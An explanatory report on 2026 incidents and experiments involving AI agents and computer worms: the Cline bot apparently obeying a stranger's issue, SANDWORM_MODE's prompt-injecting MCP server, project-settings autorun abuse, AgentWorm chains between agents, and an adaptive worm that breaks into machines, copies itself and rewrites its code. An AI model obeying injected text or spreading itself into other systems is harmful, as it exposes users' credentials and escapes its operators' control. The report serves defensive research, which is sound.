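| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately, the first of several attempts to reach Cline |
| 28 January | A stranger posts an issue on the real project that copies Khan's test |
| 31 January to 3 February | The nightly release process fails in unusual ways |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the bot within 30 minutes |
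| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working credentials for Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing credential |
| 17 February | Somebody publishes the release that installs OpenClaw |

On 11 February, Cline wrongly believed that the exposed npm token was no longer active. While replacing it, Cline had deleted a different token by mistake. Cline did check, but the npm page it used didn't list the exposed token and so showed no active tokens. Cline had also audited its past releases and found nothing unauthorised, which was true at the time.

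### How firmly the theft is linked to the bot

Cline has confirmed that the attacker published the release with the token Cline had failed to revoke. Michael Bargury, another security researcher, used a public archive of GitHub activity to recover the deleted issue from the 28 January attempt, which he describes in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). The stranger probably got the idea from Khan's public test copy of the project. Khan has denied being the stranger and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, says he did no overt testing on Cline's own project.

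The connection between these two events is an inference. Khan recognised the failures in the nightly process as typical traces of a tool he had published for this type of attack, but he couldn't tell whether the intruder had come in through the bot. He writes that whoever was behind the February release had "presumably" used the same weakness. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen, whereas The Hacker News presents the whole chain as established.

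Bargury's report attributes both the theft and the release to the stranger with high confidence. However, the working notes for that report, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), rate the claim that the stranger published the release as low confidence, for lack of direct evidence. At one point they also raise the possibility that someone else had obtained the token.

The anonymous message of 10 February is perhaps the best circumstantial evidence. Its sender claimed to have npm credentials that still worked when Cline believed it had revoked them, and the npm token did still work, which suggests that the sender had it. The message doesn't show that the sender wrote the issue of 28 January, though theft through the bot remains the most likely explanation.

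The attacker's motive is unknown too. Bargury suspects the attacker was a bug hunter, because the same GitHub account had just tried a different attack on a test project where another company invited people to look for flaws. Plate thinks the release was closer to a prank than a serious attack.

### A common-source outbreak

Nobody has reported a machine with the bad release infecting another. Every known victim got it directly from npm, so this was a common-source outbreak. Replacing one release was enough to end it, though that would not have stopped ChainDrop.

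The release did not spread from one developer's machine to another, as a worm would. To do that, the software on a victim's machine would have had to use that machine's access to compromise the next one by itself. OpenClaw was installed with no instructions to do this and was probably not running.

If the usual account of the theft is right, a person also did the work that a worm would automate. In the twenty days between the stranger's issue and the release, somebody had to collect the token, decide what to publish and publish it. The Shai-Hulud worms had already automated the equivalent steps without using an AI model. The new element in the Cline case was the probable way in, an agent that treated a stranger's text as an instruction. The project that used this agent had releases that went to thousands of developers' machines, many of which presumably ran agents of their own.

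### A forecast and a "low" rating

On 5 March Christine Lemmer-Webber, who works on secure software at Spritely, published a short essay, *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (2026). It describes the Cline release as the first real hint of an agent worm, though not quite one itself. Agents similar to OpenClaw had only just appeared and were already involved in attacks on open-source projects. In the Cline case somebody had installed one without telling it what to do, and Lemmer-Webber expected that the next attacker would. (The essay also assumes that OpenClaw was still running on many victims' machines, which is doubtful for the reasons Plate gives.)

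Lemmer-Webber made four predictions about the first major agent worm:

- It would start from a project that uses AI tools to review or write code.
- It would appear among open-source developers.
- It would use credentials it found on the machine to spread to other projects.
- It would behave unpredictably and probably switch techniques from one attack to the next, which would make it harder to detect.

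Lemmer-Webber adds that such a worm could well reach people who never chose to use agents, and advises open-source developers to avoid agent-based coding and review tools altogether. Lemmer-Webber does not expect sandboxes to solve the problem, because an agent mixes together all the permissions it has.

The second and third predictions fit the npm worms that followed, which Trent was calling routine by October. But they also fit the first Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025, so they test the forecast only weakly. The other two predictions are more specific, and ChainDrop, the largest of the later outbreaks, doesn't clearly match either. No AI review tool is known to have been involved, and there is no sign that an AI model chose ChainDrop's methods as it spread.

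In June, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that did use an AI agent, but the researchers ran it in an isolated laboratory. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Anthropic still considered such worms "months away" in October, seven months after Lemmer-Webber used the same words. Lemmer-Webber gave no deadline, so the forecast can't strictly be proved wrong, but it was evidently too early if Lemmer-Webber meant the spring or summer of 2026.

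The advisory rates the Cline release as "low" severity. Bargury objected that a breach like this is as serious as a breach can be, and other databases also treat the release as more serious. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists it as malicious code, and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026) rates it critical, although both describe OpenClaw itself as harmless.

The "low" rating remains accurate as a description of the damage. The AI Incident Database records that Cline found no evidence that user data had been exposed, and Plate advised victims that they didn't need to replace their credentials. But the stolen token was more dangerous than the rating suggests, because whoever had it could have published code that stole credentials from every machine that installed Cline during those eight hours.

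## Worms that alter the settings of AI coding tools

In the Cline incident, attackers probably manipulated the maintainers' agent, and the agents on victims' machines played no part. Other attackers in 2026 altered the AI coding tools of developers whose machines they infected. SANDWORM_MODE, disclosed in February, tried to use AI assistants to access secrets. testmetest, disclosed in October, used them to start its code when someone opened a project. Both relied on stolen credentials to spread, as the earlier npm worms had.

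### SANDWORM_MODE and its extra MCP server

The security company Socket found SANDWORM_MODE in at least 19 npm packages published under two aliases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*. The packages' names resembled those of popular software. Field Effect, another security company, reports that some imitated Claude Code and OpenClaw, so the attacker was evidently targeting people installing an AI agent.

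Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for Endor Labs, reports that the malware could steal credentials and replicate like a worm, as the Shai-Hulud worms did. Raj also identifies one interesting addition, a hostile MCP server that the malware set up on the victim's machine and registered with AI coding assistants such as Cursor. Field Effect explains that this server used prompt injection to make the assistants collect login keys and other secrets. The malware also looked for the victim's access keys to nine providers of language models, which are worth stealing because the owner pays for their use.

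The malware did not need the assistant to read the developer's files. By the time the MCP server was in place, the malware was already running with the developer's permissions and could read them itself. Using the assistant might have helped disguise the theft, since coding agents read files all day. The altered settings might also have remained if a victim deleted only the package. These advantages would make the theft harder to notice, but would not help the worm reach another machine.

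SecurityWeek describes a second use of AI, in which the malware calls Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, to rename variables, rearrange the code and add decoys. This makes copies look different, so they are harder to recognise by pattern. Lemmer-Webber predicted a worm that switches techniques from one attack to the next, but here the model changes only how the code looks.

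Socket also found that the malware stole cryptocurrency keys immediately but delayed its more noticeable operations so that a short sandbox test would miss them. Code Red II had gained a similar benefit by waiting a day before spreading. SecurityWeek mentions an inactive function that would wipe the user's files if the malware lost access to GitHub and npm.

The 19 packages aren't evidence that the malware spread either. They came from two aliases that the attacker apparently controlled, and if the malware had spread, poisoned releases would have come from other people's accounts. Infosecurity Magazine writes that it propagated through compromised npm and GitHub accounts, but its figures don't include any such accounts. npm and GitHub removed the packages and related infrastructure after the researchers contacted them.

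### Miasma and testmetest, which start when someone opens a project

The Miasma worm poisoned npm packages, but it also had a route that didn't involve npm. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that on 3 June 2026 an attacker changed the source code of several projects directly on GitHub and labelled the change as a routine update. The change added a malicious program and settings that made five developer tools, including Claude Code, run it automatically.

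Constantin (2026) reports in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response to the worm. The worm had used credentials stolen earlier. It may have altered fewer than 73 repositories, and the figure is not a count of infected machines.

Other owners were much slower to clean up. On 11 June, eight days after the attack, SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* found the malicious program in 123 repositories belonging to 56 accounts. Most of the repositories still contained it, and nearly all the clean ones had a security team. If owners were cleaning up at a steady rate, the average repository therefore stayed infectious for more than 11 days. By comparison, npm had a clean version of keyv in place after about 100 minutes.

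R is the transmission rate multiplied by the time a source stays infectious. A worm in GitHub repositories could infect people at less than a hundredth of the rate of one in npm packages and still have the same R, because the repositories can stay infectious more than a hundred times as long. It may need the extra time, since far fewer people open a given project's source code than install its package.

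testmetest used the same route in October. dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026), an AI-assisted news article in German, gives a detailed account of the findings of JFrog, a company that sells software-security tools. SafeDep had reported the campaign on 21 and 22 October, when it looked like a trial run without real victims. It consisted of npm packages with odd names, most of them ending in "testmetest", which few people would install by mistake. JFrog counted 25 package names and 82 versions, and found malicious versions of 15 of the packages. The others may have been decoys.

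JFrog then discovered that the attacker had also taken over 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 real owners. It linked the repositories to a hidden npm publisher and a store of encrypted data that was still active. The attacker had hijacked the first accounts in July. In late September, the attacker used a script to alter many repositories at once, copying dates from each project's real history so that the changes looked old. Security companies had flagged ChainDrop's npm releases within minutes, but the September changes evidently went unreported for about four weeks, until JFrog described them on 26 October.

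The AI tools gave testmetest a way to start. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, can run commands set by the project whenever a session begins. The attacker used this feature in both, and added a hostile MCP server for Cursor and an automatic task for the code editor VS Code. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the program around the AI model ran the commands without involving the model, so the attacker didn't have to fool it. The agent was still compromised in the sense used here, because somebody had altered its settings.

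Malware had already done this without AI. *Hijacked npm Packages Use Novel VSCode Autorun and Blockchain Dead Drops* (Korolevski and Benamou, 2026) describes two npm packages from June that used VS Code's automatic tasks to start a program that stole credentials and cryptocurrency. testmetest could have reached many developers through VS Code alone, but also targeting AI tools let it reach people who work in a different editor or from the command line.

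The confirmed victims are the 11 owners. The number of developers who opened one of the 42 projects and ran the code is unknown. JFrog found 27 encrypted files of the attacker's data but could not decrypt them, so it could not use them to count victims.

It is also uncertain whether testmetest has spread as a worm. dasTECHNO calls it one because the code can use stolen credentials to publish new package versions or alter more repositories. But if the attacker's own script altered the repositories in September, the code may not have spread from any of the 11 owners to another, and their credentials could have been stolen in some other way. Smith (2026), in *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point*, attributes the campaign to stolen developer credentials, which fits either explanation.

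The malware also stayed inactive when it detected a build server or a container. Build servers evidently accounted for most infections in the second Shai-Hulud wave, so avoiding them may greatly reduce how far the malware spreads. But it also makes the code less likely to run where a security company is watching.

### Why opening a project can be as risky as installing a package

Coding tools read settings from the project's folder so that everyone on a team gets the same tools and checks. Some of those settings name programs to run, so anyone who can change the project can choose what starts on a colleague's machine. Developers have long had reason to be careful about installing projects, because of install scripts. Downloading a project to look at it seemed safer, since source code does nothing until someone runs it, but coding tools have weakened that distinction.

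The recent limits on install scripts and the waiting period for new releases don't protect a developer who downloads a project straight from GitHub, because that isn't installing a package. Attackers can also lead developers to a malicious project. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran tasks from them.

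Most tools show a prompt asking whether the developer trusts the folder, and some settings take effect only if the developer agrees. SafeDep writes that anyone who opened an infected Miasma project ran the malware "with no further interaction", which may be too strong for some set-ups. dasTECHNO notes that whether a prompt appears first depends on the tool and how the user has configured it, and that JFrog doesn't address this for testmetest.

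Datadog Security Labs tested what can happen after a developer has said yes but before they have typed anything. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had the stronger protection against hooks, which are commands that an agent runs at fixed points such as the start of a session. OpenAI had added it in stages:

- Version 0.122.0 stopped Codex from loading hooks from projects the user hadn't trusted.
- Version 0.129.0 skipped each new or changed hook until the user had reviewed it.
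- Version 0.131.0 showed the user a full review screen at startup.

This review would catch a malicious hook that someone adds to a project the developer already trusts, as long as the developer reads the screen. But it covers only the hook's definition. If the hook runs a separate program, an attacker can change that program without changing the definition.

The researchers also bypassed the review entirely. In Codex, a trusted project could list an MCP server, which Codex started before the user had decided about any hooks. In Claude Code, which didn't have the same review step for hooks, the researchers used an ordinary project setting to make a routine startup check run a program from the project. Neither method required the model to respond or the user to approve a command. The researchers tested projects they had built themselves, so the results show what was possible in mid-2026, not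 how often attackers did it.

Reading through a project's settings first has the same weakness. Hooks, add-ons, editor tasks and ordinary programs in the folder can all affect what runs, and Datadog Security Labs notes that a reviewer has to find every hiding place because an attacker needs only one. Datadog offers a search for common settings of this kind, but warns that a project can be malicious even if the search finds nothing. Its main advice is to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials.

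This advice would work against a worm even if the malicious code ran, because the code would find no credentials to spread with. In the formula for the npm worms, it lowers p, the chance that an infected machine yields a usable login. It is less practical for a developer's own projects, where the agent often needs real credentials. Miasma and testmetest both altered projects that their users had reason to trust.

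### Plugin4Shell and the risk of shared tools

Plugins raise a similar problem, since an agent may update them automatically. In a guide to securing Claude Code plugins, the software company Red Hat (2026) warns that they run outside any sandbox, with all of the user's permissions. It also says that plugin updates aren't verified, so anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever its repository contains at that moment.

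Pinning is the usual remedy. The catalogue from which users choose plugins, called a marketplace, records the exact version that somebody approved, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. If an attacker later takes over the plugin's repository, users who have pinned the old version should be safe.

On 17 September 2026, three researchers at AIR Security disclosed that this protection had failed in four major coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents did not check that the code they fetched was the pinned version. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, which would run without a click from the user if automatic updates were on. According to AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, marketplaces could not fix this, and users had to update the agent itself.

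| Agent | Status on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | fixed from version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | fixed from version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | no fix |
| Gemini CLI | discontinued, with no fix to come |

The table is based on Sakis's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), a post on a personal technology blog. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) names the same two versions in early October.

The millions of affected agents in AIR Security's headline had the flaw but were not necessarily attacked. An attacker would have needed control of a plugin's repository, and could then have reached only that plugin's users. AIR Security sells a service that scans agents' add-ons, so it has an interest in making the risk sound large.

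*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a single flaw common to all four products, even though different companies make them. A shared flaw could help a worm spread. Suppose that a worm using such a flaw would have an R of 3 if every developer were exposed, and that four agents each have a quarter of the users. If only one agent has the flaw, three out of four attempts fail and R is 0.75, so the outbreak dies out. If all four have it, R is 3. Fixing two of them lowers R to 1.5, which is still enough for the worm to spread.

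The example assumes equal mixing, so it probably understates the danger of a flaw in just one agent. Colleagues tend to use the same tools, so a worm that reached one user of the vulnerable agent would often find others nearby, as Code Red II did with web servers.

Having only a few tools also helps defenders, because four vendors can fix a flaw for nearly everyone. That was not possible when Slammer struck, because the vulnerable database engine was hidden in so many companies' products. But the vendor has to release a fix, and users have to install it. People who stay with Gemini CLI will still have the flaw.

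The attackers behind Miasma and testmetest wrote separate settings for each tool, and every tool followed them, so neither attack needed a flaw that the tools shared. A team that used several different agents would have been no safer from these attacks.

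## The AgentWorm experiment, in which infection passed from agent to agent

The worms that altered AI tools' settings in 2026 used stolen credentials to reach the next developer. Researchers have also built worms that consist only of text, which one AI agent reads, keeps and repeats to another. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) described an early one, Morris II, which spread between email assistants they had written themselves. An infected email entered an assistant's archive of past messages, and the assistant could later copy the text into an email to someone else. In a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues report that about one in five emails written by the model infected a new assistant. In the conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), they add that each infected assistant infected 20 others within one to three days.

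*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Each town started with one infected agent. The number of infected agents followed an S-shaped curve, as the susceptible-infected (SI) model predicts when all agents are equally likely to meet, and in the town of 50 the infection reached everyone in about 11 turns. The spread depended on a trick that made agents rate the infecting text as important enough to remember. Without it, the infection died out after three turns.

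### 2,250 trials with OpenClaw agents

Both of these studies used agents built for the experiment, whereas *AgentWorm*, by Yihao Zhang and colleagues, used unmodified copies of OpenClaw, the agent that the malicious Cline release had installed. OpenClaw keeps its settings and memory between sessions, and it can install skills and join group chats with people and other agents. The project counted more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. The researchers ran their copies on a single computer in an isolated network. These copies shared no files and could exchange messages only through a relay that imitated a chat service.

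In each trial, the researchers infected one agent by script and then left it to talk to a second. The infection could travel through a web page, a skill or a direct chat message. It carried one of three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its processing power, or fetching further orders from the attacker. The researchers ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each of the nine combinations of route and task on each of five AI models. An infected agent had up to three attempts of eight conversational turns each, and nobody intervened.

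A trial counted as a success only if the infection outlasted the conversation, the harmful task ran after a restart, and the newly infected agent passed the infection on when it received an ordinary request in a new chat. All three happened in 63% of trials.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
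| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most reliable route overall, and the only one that worked more than half the time on Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. GLM-5 usually resisted the web pages and direct messages but not the skills. The researchers had put the skill packages in place beforehand, so the trials apparently didn't test whether the malware scanning on OpenClaw's public marketplace would catch them. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

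The first attempt at infection succeeded in 46% of trials on average, and the second and third raised the total to 63%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would have reached about 81%. An agent that refused once was therefore more likely than average to refuse again, so an infected agent can't infect every target just by trying repeatedly.

### Chains of up to five agents

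The researchers then followed 90 chains of infection for up to five handoffs each. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 handoffs, and those that used web pages averaged 4.1. In both cases every agent passed on the same file or address, so the malicious text stayed intact. Chains of direct messages averaged 3.0, because each agent reworded the text and it gradually lost its tone of authority. The chance of each further handoff was 74%, and at that rate about 22% of chains would continue for another five.

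These chains make AgentWorm a worm in the sense used here. It spread between agents on one computer, but the agents shared no files, so running them on separate computers would probably have made little difference. The chain experiments seem to have used MiniMax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the easiest to infect, so chains might be shorter with the other models.

No infected agent recovered by itself. In a separate set of 90 trials, the infection was still present after five restarts every time.

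Zhang and colleagues also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, an independently developed agent. Hermes scans skills before installing them, and its scanner blocked the original harmful tasks in every attempt. Modified versions passed the scanner, and 57% of 60 trials succeeded, compared with 91% for skills on OpenClaw with the same model. The success rate was lower partly because Hermes loads a skill's full text only when a conversation needs it.

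### Instructions, blocked commands and the sandbox

Many OpenClaw users try to protect their agents by adding warnings to the agents' written instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested warnings taken from the OpenClaw community on four of the five models. Without any warning, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials on these models. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and a warning to treat outside content as data rather than instructions reduced it to 53%. With 180 trials per warning, the difference between these two results could easily be chance. Under the strictest warning, which prohibited the agent from ever changing its own settings at the request of outsiders, the worm still succeeded in 37% of trials.

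Warnings offer limited protection because the model has to weigh them against the malicious text. Once the infection is in place, the agent reads both from the same source, gives them equal authority and tends to follow whichever is more specific.

OpenClaw also has security controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. The table shows how often each stage of the infection succeeded with the same four models.

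| Control | Infection outlasted the conversation | Harmful task ran | Agent passed it on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Commands blocked or restricted | 75% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restricting commands stopped the harm but hardly affected the spread, leaving infected agents that Zhang and colleagues call "asymptomatic carriers". The overall success rate fell to zero only because an attack had to complete the harmful task to count as a success. An operator who checked for damage would find none, even though the agent was still infecting others. A harmful task that needed no commands could get around the restriction.

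The sandbox stopped all three stages because it discards the agent's changes when the session ends, presumably including changes the user wanted to keep. It worked equally well for every model and route. The researchers caution that a flaw in the sandbox could still let an infection out.

Few OpenClaw users seem to have restricted their agents. On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected the OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub, and could read 82 of them. None had the sandbox switched on and only three restricted commands, although 51 required a login to reach the agent. A login requirement doesn't help here, because the malicious text arrives in a chat that the agent has already joined. Inconvenience may be one reason for the weak settings. One user, who reported that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, went back to an older version.

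These 82 files are not a random sample of the 40,000 active copies. Most were templates or backups, and only 14 came from active installations. Even if those 14 were representative, finding no sandbox among them would be consistent with up to about one in five active installations having one. The survey also doesn't show that every agent without a sandbox could have been infected, since this depends on the agent's model and on who can send it messages.

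Other defences try to recognise the copying. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares what a model reads with what it writes. It caught every copy of Morris II and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases, or about three a day for an assistant that handles 200 emails a day. Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that sent it. Labels alone reduced the attack's success by only 5%, but no attack succeeded when they combined the labels with special symbols that marked text from other agents. The symbols alone had also stopped every attack until the researchers adapted the attack, after which 76% succeeded. An adapted attack may therefore also get past the combination.

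*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) covers three open-source agent systems, which it leaves unnamed while their developers work on fixes. Infection passed through chains of three agents on each system, and through one chain that crossed between systems. Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, tracks where text came from. If an agent saves text that an outsider may have influenced, RTW-A doesn't let the agent read that text back while the agent still has permission to do anything risky. Agents can't avoid reading some outside material, such as incoming messages, and after reading it an agent temporarily loses the ability to send messages to other agents, run commands or change stored files that it will later read.

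Zha and Wang prove that these rules prevent a worm from persisting and spreading, provided the software catches every relevant read and treats everything an exposed agent writes as suspect. In tests on one of the three systems, the defence blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated. They report that normal work continued, but give no figures for how often the rules blocked something legitimate. The rules might interfere a good deal with coding agents, because much of their work involves reading strangers' text and then running commands.

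### The projection for 40,000 agents

AgentWorm's SIS projection, mentioned earlier, extends these results to all 40,000 active copies of OpenClaw. Let k be the number of other agents that each agent contacts per cycle, a the worm's success rate, and c the share of infected agents that operators clean per cycle. The paper converts these into a transmission rate b and a cleaning rate g:

b = ln(1 + k·a)

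g = −ln(1 − c)

The resting level is then 1 − g/b, as in any SIS model. With 5 contacts, a success rate of 63% and 5% of infections cleaned per cycle, b is 1.42 and g is 0.051, so about 96% of the agents are infected at any given time. The table gives this case and three others. Its last column comes from a slightly different calculation, which updates the number of infected agents once per cycle and doesn't allow an agent to be infected and cleaned in the same cycle.

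| Contacts per cycle | Cleaned per cycle | The paper's "R0" | R = b/g | Resting level, paper's formula | Resting level, cycle by cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 3.15 | 28 | 96% | 95% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.15 | 2.1 | 51% | 65% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.63 | 9.5 | 90% | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.7 | 0 | 21% |

The paper uses R0 for k·a, the number of new infections that one agent causes per cycle. This differs from the reproduction number because it leaves out how long an infection lasts. The first two rows have the same R0, although operators clean ten times as many agents in the second. In the third row R0 is below 1, which would normally mean that the worm dies out. But agents there stay infected for about 20 cycles, long enough to infect many others, and the worm ends up in about 90% of agents. The paper uses the ratio b/g for its threshold, so the error is mainly in the name, but its R0 is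 not comparable with that of other outbreaks.

The extinction in the last row is less certain than it looks. Suppose 100 infected agents each contact one other agent and together cause 63 new infections. In the paper's formula, operators in effect clean half of all 163, which leaves about 82, and the worm dies out. If they can clean only half of the original 100, the remaining 50 and the 63 new infections add up to 113, and the worm keeps spreading. Whether it survives therefore depends on how quickly operators find new infections within a cycle, which nobody has measured.

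The formula also implies that the written warnings would achieve little on their own. With 5 contacts and 5% cleaning, reducing the success rate from 65% to 37% lowers the resting level only from 96% to 95%.

The number of contacts is an assumption, like the cleaning rate. Zhang and colleagues call five a conservative figure, but they didn't observe how many other agents a real OpenClaw agent interacts with. They also didn't specify how long a cycle lasts, so the projection doesn't show whether the outbreak would take a day or a year. Each contact represents a full trial of up to 24 conversation turns devoted to infecting one agent.

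The projection may understate the spread because it uses the rate at which all three stages succeeded, although an agent can infect others without running the harmful task. Averaged over the five models, 73% of agents passed the infection on, compared with the 63% used in the projection. However, growing from one infected agent to 40,000 would take at least seven cycles, so many of the copies would be more than five handoffs from the original. The experiment didn't test chains that long, and the direct messages were already losing their effect within five handoffs.

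The assumption that a cleaned agent can catch the worm again is too pessimistic if operators turn on the sandbox when they clean it.

Uniform mixing is another simplification, but a more realistic pattern wouldn't necessarily slow the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an invented example with two groups of agents, neither of which could sustain an outbreak alone. Because the groups also infect each other, the combined reproduction number is 1.092, just above the threshold of 1. Isolating the agents and limiting what they store lowers it to 0.381.

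Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly than their experiment suggests. Real chats are full of other messages, which would make the malicious one less prominent to an agent. People in the chat might notice an odd request to change an agent's settings and step in. Some operators have changed the default settings, and chat platforms may shorten or remove the messages. The researchers don't quantify any of these effects.

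### A measured R between 1.3 and 2.1

AgentWorm's projection had to assume how often agents come into contact with the infection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) later measured this in an experiment where each simulated person had an OpenClaw assistant with a private memory. The assistants never communicated directly, but they read and wrote documents that their users exchanged. The researchers ran four AI models in three simulated communities of 30 assistants, starting each run with three infected documents.

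Assistants infected early in a run each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, far fewer than the 28 in the table's first row. Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, rather than exponentially. The main limit was how often clean assistants came into contact with infected documents. When a clean assistant read a document, the chance that it was infected ranged from 18% to 55%, depending on the model. If it was, the assistant adopted the attacker's goal in 69% to 100% of cases. Even with this modest R, the worm reached 60% to 100% of assistants by the end.

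The spread was also very uneven. About 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. Some of those that infected no others may have been infected too late in the run to pass it on. Even so, an outbreak that starts from a single agent would be more likely to die out than AgentWorm's projection suggests, unless that agent's documents have many readers.

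The measured R can't be applied directly to real workplaces. The researchers designed the communities so that outbreaks would neither die out nor spread to everyone too easily. The attack also relied on an outside service, run by the attacker, that restored the malicious text whenever an assistant sent it a document. Allowing assistants to contact only approved outside addresses would block this service. The researchers also tested a version of the attack without the service, on one model and in smaller communities. It infected only 21% of assistants and reached a third handoff in 12% of runs.

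The study included an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Finding an attack that spread through it took 4,002 test runs, compared with 109 for the easiest of the four models. The researchers gave up on another model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs because of the cost. They see this as a sign that stronger models make such attacks more expensive to develop but not impossible.

The documents also give some support to the assumption that cleaned agents can be reinfected. One document infected new readers over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't protect it if its user opens such a document again. Checking what assistants store could interrupt the cycle even if some infected documents are never found. A standard classifier flagged all the infected memories from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless ones.

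## Experiments in which an AI agent breaks into the next machine itself

The text worms in *AgentWorm* and similar experiments could infect only a machine already running an agent that would read and obey them. But an AI agent that can break into computers can look for a weakness in the next machine, get in and start a copy of itself there, whether or not the owner uses AI. Researchers tested parts of this process in 2026, and in July of that year an AI agent broke into a company's real systems.

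### An adaptive worm on 33 machines

The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues described in June 2026 consists of an AI model and a program that lets the model run commands on other machines. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it without going through a company that could refuse requests or close an account. It needs a large graphics processor (GPU) of the kind used in data centres. When the worm takes over a machine that has one, it can install another copy of the model there. On other machines it installs only the program, which relies on a copy of the model running elsewhere.

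The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, five of which stood for machines with a GPU. They had planted at least one weakness in every machine, either a documented software flaw or a setup mistake such as a default password. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from a single machine and let it run for seven days without intervening. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and started functioning copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or about 62% of the network. Copies produced further copies for up to seven generations.

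The table adds up the attempts from all 15 runs.

| Stage | Attempts that got this far | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a machine | 954 | |
| Identified the planted weakness | 785 | 82% |
| Gained full control | 346 | 44% |
| Started a working copy | 306 | 88% |

Only about a third of the attempts produced a new copy. Most failures came after the worm had identified the weakness, usually because the model chose a suitable attack but wrote faulty code for it. The worm still spread far because other copies could attack a machine where the first had failed.

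The researchers also made the worm's task easier in two ways. They gave the model prepared tools for installing its own software, because it often made mistakes at this step. These tools largely explain the 88%. They also ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs rather than on the captured machines, and warn that this may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker with one GPU. In a separate test of the complete installation, including the model, 69% of 32 attempts succeeded.

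Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. Guan and colleagues kept the network isolated with controls outside the virtual machines, because the worm could have tampered with any safeguard inside them.

### Five days to reach half the network

The adaptive worm took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, while Code Red reached half of its roughly 360,000 victims in about six hours. In a susceptible-infected (SI) model, a worm that starts on one machine and reaches half of 33 in five days has a transmission rate b of about 0.7 per day and a doubling time of one day. Code Red had a doubling time of 23 minutes, so by this measure the adaptive worm was about 60 times slower.

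The comparison is rough because the number of infected machines rose in a roughly straight line at first, then more slowly once the difficult machines were left, rather than following an SI curve. A network of 33 machines is also too small to show much exponential growth, since four doublings from the first infection cover about half of it.

The worm spreads slowly because each copy has to examine its target, guess what is wrong with it and test the guess, whereas Code Red sent the same attack to every address. This process also makes the worm adaptable. It would spread faster with a more accurate model, since two thirds of the attempts in this experiment were wasted.

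If defenders took 12 hours to respond, Code Red would already have infected nearly all of its victims, but the adaptive worm, at the pace of this experiment, would have infected only a few machines. This comparison assumes that somebody notices the worm. The experiment doesn't show how long that would take, because the network had no software for detecting intruders and the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide.

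### What patching can still do

Guan and colleagues argue that patching one flaw cannot stop such a worm, because it can look for another way in. One patch protected any machine from the Slammer worm, but in this experiment the weaknesses varied from machine to machine, so a single patch would have protected only the machines with the flaw it fixed. Vendors also cannot issue a patch for a default password, and the worm exploited set-up mistakes about as well as documented flaws. Averaged by machine, it succeeded in 55% of attempts on set-up mistakes and 52% on documented flaws.

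The worm could also exploit flaws that were unknown when its model was trained. Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, and the worm could look up published information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The Witty worm had appeared the day after the flaw it exploited was announced, but a person had to write it. A worm that can exploit newly announced flaws by itself would leave administrators less time to install a patch, and many already take weeks.

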